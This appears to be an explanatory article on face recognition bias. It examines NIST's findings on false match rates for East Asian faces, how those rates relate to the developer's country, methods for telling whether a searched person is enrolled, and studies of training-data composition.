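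The Security Industry Association makes the same generalization, and adds that large ratios can hide small error rates. In its example, an algorithm has a false match rate of 0.1% for black women, ten times the rate for white men. This one-to-one rate is less reassuring in a search. If the software compared a black woman with 1,000 other black women, it would produce one false match on average. The association is right that small galleries, such as the 250 passengers on a flight, limit the problem, but police galleries can hold millions of people.

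To put the error rates in context, ITIF applied them to the 25,102 searches that San Diego police ran against 1.8 million mugshots in 2018. If half of the people searched for were enrolled, and the threshold allowed one false positive per 1,000 searches for people who were not, ITIF calculates that NEC-3 would produce 13 false positives and miss 33 people. This assumes that the police photos were as good as NIST's and that the same average error rates apply to everyone. The results also depend on the threshold. If it were set to zero, all 12,551 searches for people who were not enrolled would produce false positives.

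### Telling whether the person is enrolled

Investigators would make fewer mistakes if they knew which searches could not succeed. To identify these searches, Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues look at how the top candidate's other photos rank. If the candidate is the person in the probe, those photos should also rank near the top. A stranger who came first because of a similar beard or expression may look less like the probe in other photos, so those would rank much lower.

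To test this, Bhatta and colleagues used people with at least five photos each, mostly from a public mugshot collection. They searched for each person twice, once with four of the person's older photos in the gallery and once with none. They then trained a small neural network to tell the two cases apart from the ranks of the top candidate's three other photos. With a recognition model called AdaFace, the network was right for black men 97.7% of the time with good probes and 93.3% with low-resolution ones. A score threshold was right only about 71% of the time with good probes. Accuracy differed little between demographic groups, though it was somewhat lower for women in some conditions. However, Bhatta and colleagues trained a separate network for each group and level of photo quality, which would be awkward for police who receive every kind of photo.

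Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, tried a method that needs only one enrolled photo per person. They ran each search through ten versions of AdaFace, trained from different starting points, and treated the person as enrolled only if all ten ranked the same candidate first. For comparison, they set a score threshold on good photos and kept it fixed. The ranges below cover nine galleries:

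| Probe photo | Enrolled people accepted: fixed threshold | Enrolled people accepted: ten versions agree | Others rejected: fixed threshold | Others rejected: ten versions agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mugshot | 98.9–99.8% | 99.9–100% | 99.7–99.9% | 91.7–94.3% |
| Reduced to 18 by 18 pixels | 22.8–43.7% | 78.1–91.4% | 100% | 95.8–96.8% |
| Reduced to 14 by 14 pixels | 0.6–1.7% | 27.7–46.3% | 100% | 97.2–98.4% |

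With good photos, the threshold was clearly better. In 10,000 searches for people who were not enrolled, it would have produced 10 to 30 false leads, compared with 570 to 830 for the agreement method. It also did far better than the threshold in the 2025 experiment, probably because Bhatta and colleagues had chosen a very strict one. But at 18 by 18 pixels, the fixed threshold rejected more than half of the enrolled people, and at 14 by 14 pixels it rejected nearly all of them. The agreement method accepted far more of them at both sizes, and when it accepted someone, it identified them correctly at least 97% of the time.

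Pangelinan and colleagues used only mugshots of black men, so this experiment can't show whether the method works equally well for other groups. Their largest gallery held about 13,000 people, roughly a thousandth of the 12 million in NIST's largest. A bigger gallery contains more lookalikes, so the ten versions have more chances to match the same wrong person.

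## Developer country and false positives on East Asian faces

Most verification algorithms in the study had high false positive rates on East Asian faces, but several from China did not. Grother and colleagues compared photos of people born in 24 countries, both within and between countries. They compared each of 442,019 immigration application photos with 441,517 photos of other people, and ran these 195 billion impostor comparisons with 126 verification algorithms. They kept each algorithm at its mugshot threshold, with a target false match rate (FMR) of 0.00003.

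The results for each algorithm form a heatmap, with a column for each country where the enrolled person was born and a row for each country where the impostor was born. Each cell contains the base-10 logarithm of the false match rate, so −3 means one false match in 1,000 comparisons and −4 means one in 10,000. To separate the effect of country from those of sex and age, each heatmap covers people of one sex aged 35 to 50. High rates cluster in blocks where both people come from the same region. The East Asian block often splits into a northern part (China, Japan and Korea) and a southern part (the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam), with fewer false matches between the two parts than within each.

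### Two algorithms compared

For pairs of Chinese men, the value is −2.99 for the Imperial College algorithm and −4.53 for an algorithm from Yitu, a company in Shanghai. As rates, these are:

Imperial College: 10^−2.99 ≈ 0.00102, or 34 times the target

Yitu: 10^−4.53 ≈ 0.0000295, or almost exactly the target

The same conversion for other pairs of men from one country gives:

| Both men born in | Imperial College: one false match in | Yitu: one false match in | Yitu's rate is lower by a factor of |
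|---|---|---|---|
| China | 980 | 34,000 | 35 |
| Vietnam | 680 | 9,100 | 13 |
| South Korea | 930 | 10,000 | 11 |
| Thailand | 1,400 | 12,000 | 9 |
| Japan | 1,100 | 7,200 | 6 |
| Philippines | 780 | 3,400 | 4 |
| India | 3,800 | 22,000 | 6 |
| Ghana | 1,600 | 5,400 | 3 |
| Somalia | 150 | 400 | 3 |
| Poland | 30,000 | 31,000 | 1 |

Grother and colleagues describe Yitu's rates within East Asia and West Africa as near the target, but the heatmap supports a weaker claim. Outside China, the East Asian rates were about 3 to 10 times the target, and the West African rates were about 3 to 6 times. These are still much lower than Imperial College's rates, which were 24 to 49 times the target in East Asia and 15 to 21 times in West Africa.

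A generally better algorithm might have lower false positive rates for every group, but Yitu's advantage was much larger for Chinese men than for anyone else. Its advantage for Japanese men was only about as large as for Indian men, and its advantage for Filipino men was smaller. The rates for Polish men could hardly differ between algorithms, because NIST set the thresholds on mugshots of white men.

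### Which developers avoided the rise

Grother and colleagues name seven Chinese developers whose algorithms had much lower false match rates than usual across East Asia: Megvii, Meiya, Hikvision, Dahua, X-Laboratory, Yitu and the film academy of Shanghai University. An algorithm from Tencent's Deepsea lab showed the same pattern, though less clearly for Southeast Asian faces. Star Hybrid's algorithm had lower rates only in comparisons involving Chinese people. There is some support from a second set of photos, mugshots, in which Yitu's algorithm and some others from China also had a smaller rise in false matches for Asian women.

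Other Chinese algorithms, such as those from Alphaface, Deepglint and SenseTime, had the usual high false positive rates on faces from across East Asia. The report concludes that developing an algorithm in China is not enough to prevent these higher rates.

Two of these three counterexamples, Alphaface and SenseTime, are less clear than Deepglint. A footnote elsewhere in the report contradicts the use of Alphaface as a counterexample by listing it among the East Asian algorithms that tend to have lower rates on East Asian faces. One of SenseTime's algorithms had high false match rates for almost every pair of countries, probably because its threshold was set on mugshots and did not suit application photos. Its high East Asian rates therefore partly reflect the threshold, although its rates still varied between regions in the usual way.

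The local advantage did not appear in South Asia either. Lookman and Tiger IT, which Grother and colleagues understood to be developers from India and Bangladesh, did not reach the target rate on South Asian faces. Two developers are too few to generalize about the region.

### "Developed in Asia"

In its press release, NIST reports no dramatic difference in false positives between Asian and Caucasian faces for "algorithms developed in Asia". This is broader than the finding in the report, which concerns a number of algorithms from China, and it doesn't account for the Chinese counterexamples or the South Asian developers. The footnote that mentions Alphaface also lists Toshiba, a Japanese company, which provides a little evidence from outside China, but one company isn't enough to support a claim about Asia as a whole.

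NIST also states that algorithms developed in the United States had similarly high false positive rates for Asians, African Americans and native groups. African Americans and American Indians live in the United States, so an algorithm evidently does not have low false positive rates for every group in the country where it was developed. If developer country matters because of training photos, the groups most common in those photos probably benefit most.

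### The training data explanation

The usual explanation for the Chinese results is that the developers trained their algorithms on many East Asian faces. This is correct only if developers in China use more East Asian faces than developers elsewhere, and if training on more faces from a group lowers that group's false positive rate.

NIST had little direct evidence for the first premise. At a meeting in London in October 2017, Yitu reported that its training data included about a billion photos of Chinese nationals, but it did not give the number of people. Grother and colleagues don't know whether Yitu also used other photos. They had no such statement from most developers, and they warn that some multinationals do their research outside their home country and that training photos may come from elsewhere too. Craig Watson, a manager at NIST, said in Scientific American's *How NIST Tested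 Facial Recognition Algorithms for Racial Bias* that NIST did not know what the algorithms were trained on and was assuming that those from Asian countries had used more Asian faces.

An older study had the same problem. Phillips, Jiang and colleagues (2011), in *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, tested whether algorithms resemble people, who tend to recognize faces of their own race more accurately. They used results from a 2006 NIST competition and combined five algorithms from China, Japan and Korea into an "East Asian" algorithm, and eight from France, Germany and the United States into a "Western" one. Because each algorithm had its own scale, they subtracted the median from its score sₖ and divided by a measure of spread, the median absolute deviation (MAD), before adding the results:

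combined score = Σ (sₖ − medianₖ) / MADₖ

They then compared about 205,000 pairs of East Asian faces and 3.4 million pairs of Caucasian faces. At the low false match rates that security systems need, the East Asian algorithm was more accurate on East Asian faces and the Western algorithm on Caucasian faces. A second test used only 80 pairs matched for sex and age, and measured accuracy across all false match rates. Both algorithms did better on Caucasian faces in that test, but the gap was much larger for the Western algorithm.

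The link between developer region and accuracy appeared in both tests, but its form depended on how Phillips and colleagues measured accuracy. They did not report false positives and false negatives separately at one threshold, so their results can't show which type of error caused the difference. They had no access to the training sets, but thought that all the developers had probably used one collection in which 70% of faces were Caucasian and 22% East Asian. They suggested that the East Asian developers might have added more East Asian faces of their own.

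Even if Chinese developers trained their algorithms on more East Asian faces, something else could explain their results. Grother and colleagues write that the cause might be training data "or perhaps some other factor intrinsic to the development". For example, a company with mostly Chinese customers might test its prototypes on Chinese faces and keep the version with the fewest false matches. Yitu's lower rates in West Africa are also hard to attribute to photos of Chinese nationals. They could come from a better algorithm or from training photos that Yitu did not mention.

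The counterexamples are also inconclusive. Deepglint's high false positive rates on East Asian faces would fit the explanation if the company trained mostly on Western faces, but would count against it if the company used as many Chinese faces as Yitu. NIST could not check because it did not have the developers' training records.

The results show that high false positive rates on East Asian faces are not inevitable. Yitu's algorithm had about the same false match rate for Chinese men as for Polish men, using the same kind of photos and one threshold. Chinese faces therefore can't be so alike that software must confuse them more often. Grother and colleagues count this algorithm among the most accurate they tested, so it probably didn't achieve the low rate simply by giving low scores to all pairs of Chinese faces, including two photos of the same person. But overall accuracy doesn't rule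 that out, and the heatmaps cover only pairs of different people.

### Experiments with training data

Researchers can test the second premise by training the same network on different mixes of faces. Kolla and Savadamuthu (2022), in *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*, did this 16 times. Most of their training sets came from a collection with 7,000 people in each of four groups, which it labels African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. They tested each version on 6,000 genuine pairs and 6,000 impostor pairs per group:

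| Training faces | Accuracy on Asian faces | Accuracy on Caucasian faces |
|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 94.4% | 97.0% |
| All except Asian | 85.6% | 96.3% |
| All except African | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| All except Caucasian | 93.9% | 92.1% |
| All except Indian | 94.7% | 96.6% |
| Asian only | 89.2% | 81.2% |
| Caucasian only | 77.7% | 92.4% |

Removing the Asian faces from the training set raised the error rate on Asian faces from 5.6% to 14.4%. Removing any other group shrank the set by about as much but changed accuracy on Asian faces by at most 1.1 percentage points. This is good evidence that accuracy on Asian faces depended on having Asian faces in the training set, not just on the set's size.

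Even when all four groups were equally represented in the training set, the network made nearly twice as many errors on Asian faces as on Caucasian ones. Kolla and Savadamuthu partly blame photo quality, which was lowest for the Asian faces in both training and testing. They also trained the network on a much larger collection of about 5 million photos, of which only 6.6% were of Asian people. Accuracy rose to 96.4% on Asian faces and 99.0% on Caucasian faces. The gap was still 2.6 percentage points, but the error rate on Asian faces was now 3.7 times the rate on Caucasian faces. The larger collection was therefore as fair as the balanced one when measured by the difference in accuracy, but less fair when measured by the ratio of error rates.

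These accuracy figures combine false positives with false negatives, and Kolla and Savadamuthu chose a separate threshold for each group. A passport gate with one threshold for everyone could have quite different gaps. Their results on thresholds are closer to NIST's question. For each group, they found the distance between two faces at which 0.1% of impostor pairs would wrongly match. This distance was largest for the group on which they had trained the network, which means that impostors from that group were easier to tell apart and would produce fewer false matches at a single threshold. With the balanced training set, the distances were similar for all four groups.

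This supports the second premise, but not at the error rates in NIST's test. A false match rate of 0.1% is 33 times NIST's target, and with 6,000 impostor pairs per group it means only six false matches in each. Small differences in the threshold could matter much more at NIST's stricter setting.

Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, tried 89 mixes drawn from the same collection, each with 18 photos of each of 5,000 people. Accuracy was more even across groups with 30% African faces and 23.3% from each other group than with equal shares, and the average was the same, at 75%. Accuracy was most even with 75% Asian and 25% African faces.

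Gwilliam and colleagues also found that training only on African faces gave more even results than balanced training, whereas Kolla and Savadamuthu found the opposite. Training set size may explain the disagreement, since Gwilliam and colleagues used 90,000 photos per mix and Kolla and Savadamuthu's balanced set had 1.25 million. The networks Gwilliam and colleagues trained were right only about three-quarters of the time, compared with half for guessing, so their best mix is a poor guide for commercial developers.

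Both teams used the same test photos, which differ between groups in more than race. Kolla and Savadamuthu estimate that women make up 32% of the Asian test set but less than 2% of the African one. *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?* (2023) similarly criticizes datasets that balance only the number of people and photos, because head pose, brightness and image quality can still differ. On a test set better balanced for such factors, leading models were still least accurate on Asian women and most accurate on white men.

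### NIST's current measure

The current table from NIST also compares false match rates in East Asia and Eastern Europe directly for each verification algorithm. For each region, it takes the geometric mean of ten rates, one for each combination of five age groups and two sexes, and then divides:

ratio = (geometric mean FMR in East Asia) / (geometric mean FMR in Eastern Europe)

As a rough guide, the 2019 rates for Chinese and Polish men alone would give a ratio of 30 for Imperial College's algorithm and 0.9 for Yitu's.

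A regional ratio can hide differences between countries. In 2019, Yitu's false match rate for Filipino men was ten times its rate for Chinese men. NIST also pairs impostors by region, so a Korean man's photo may be compared with a Vietnamese man's. Such pairs produced fewer false matches in 2019 than pairs from the same country, so the table may understate the risk from a thief who uses a compatriot's passport.

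On the same page, NIST writes that under-representing a group in the training photos can shift that group's similarity scores and so cause more false positives. Readers can't test this with the table, because it doesn't include the developer's country or any information about the training photos.
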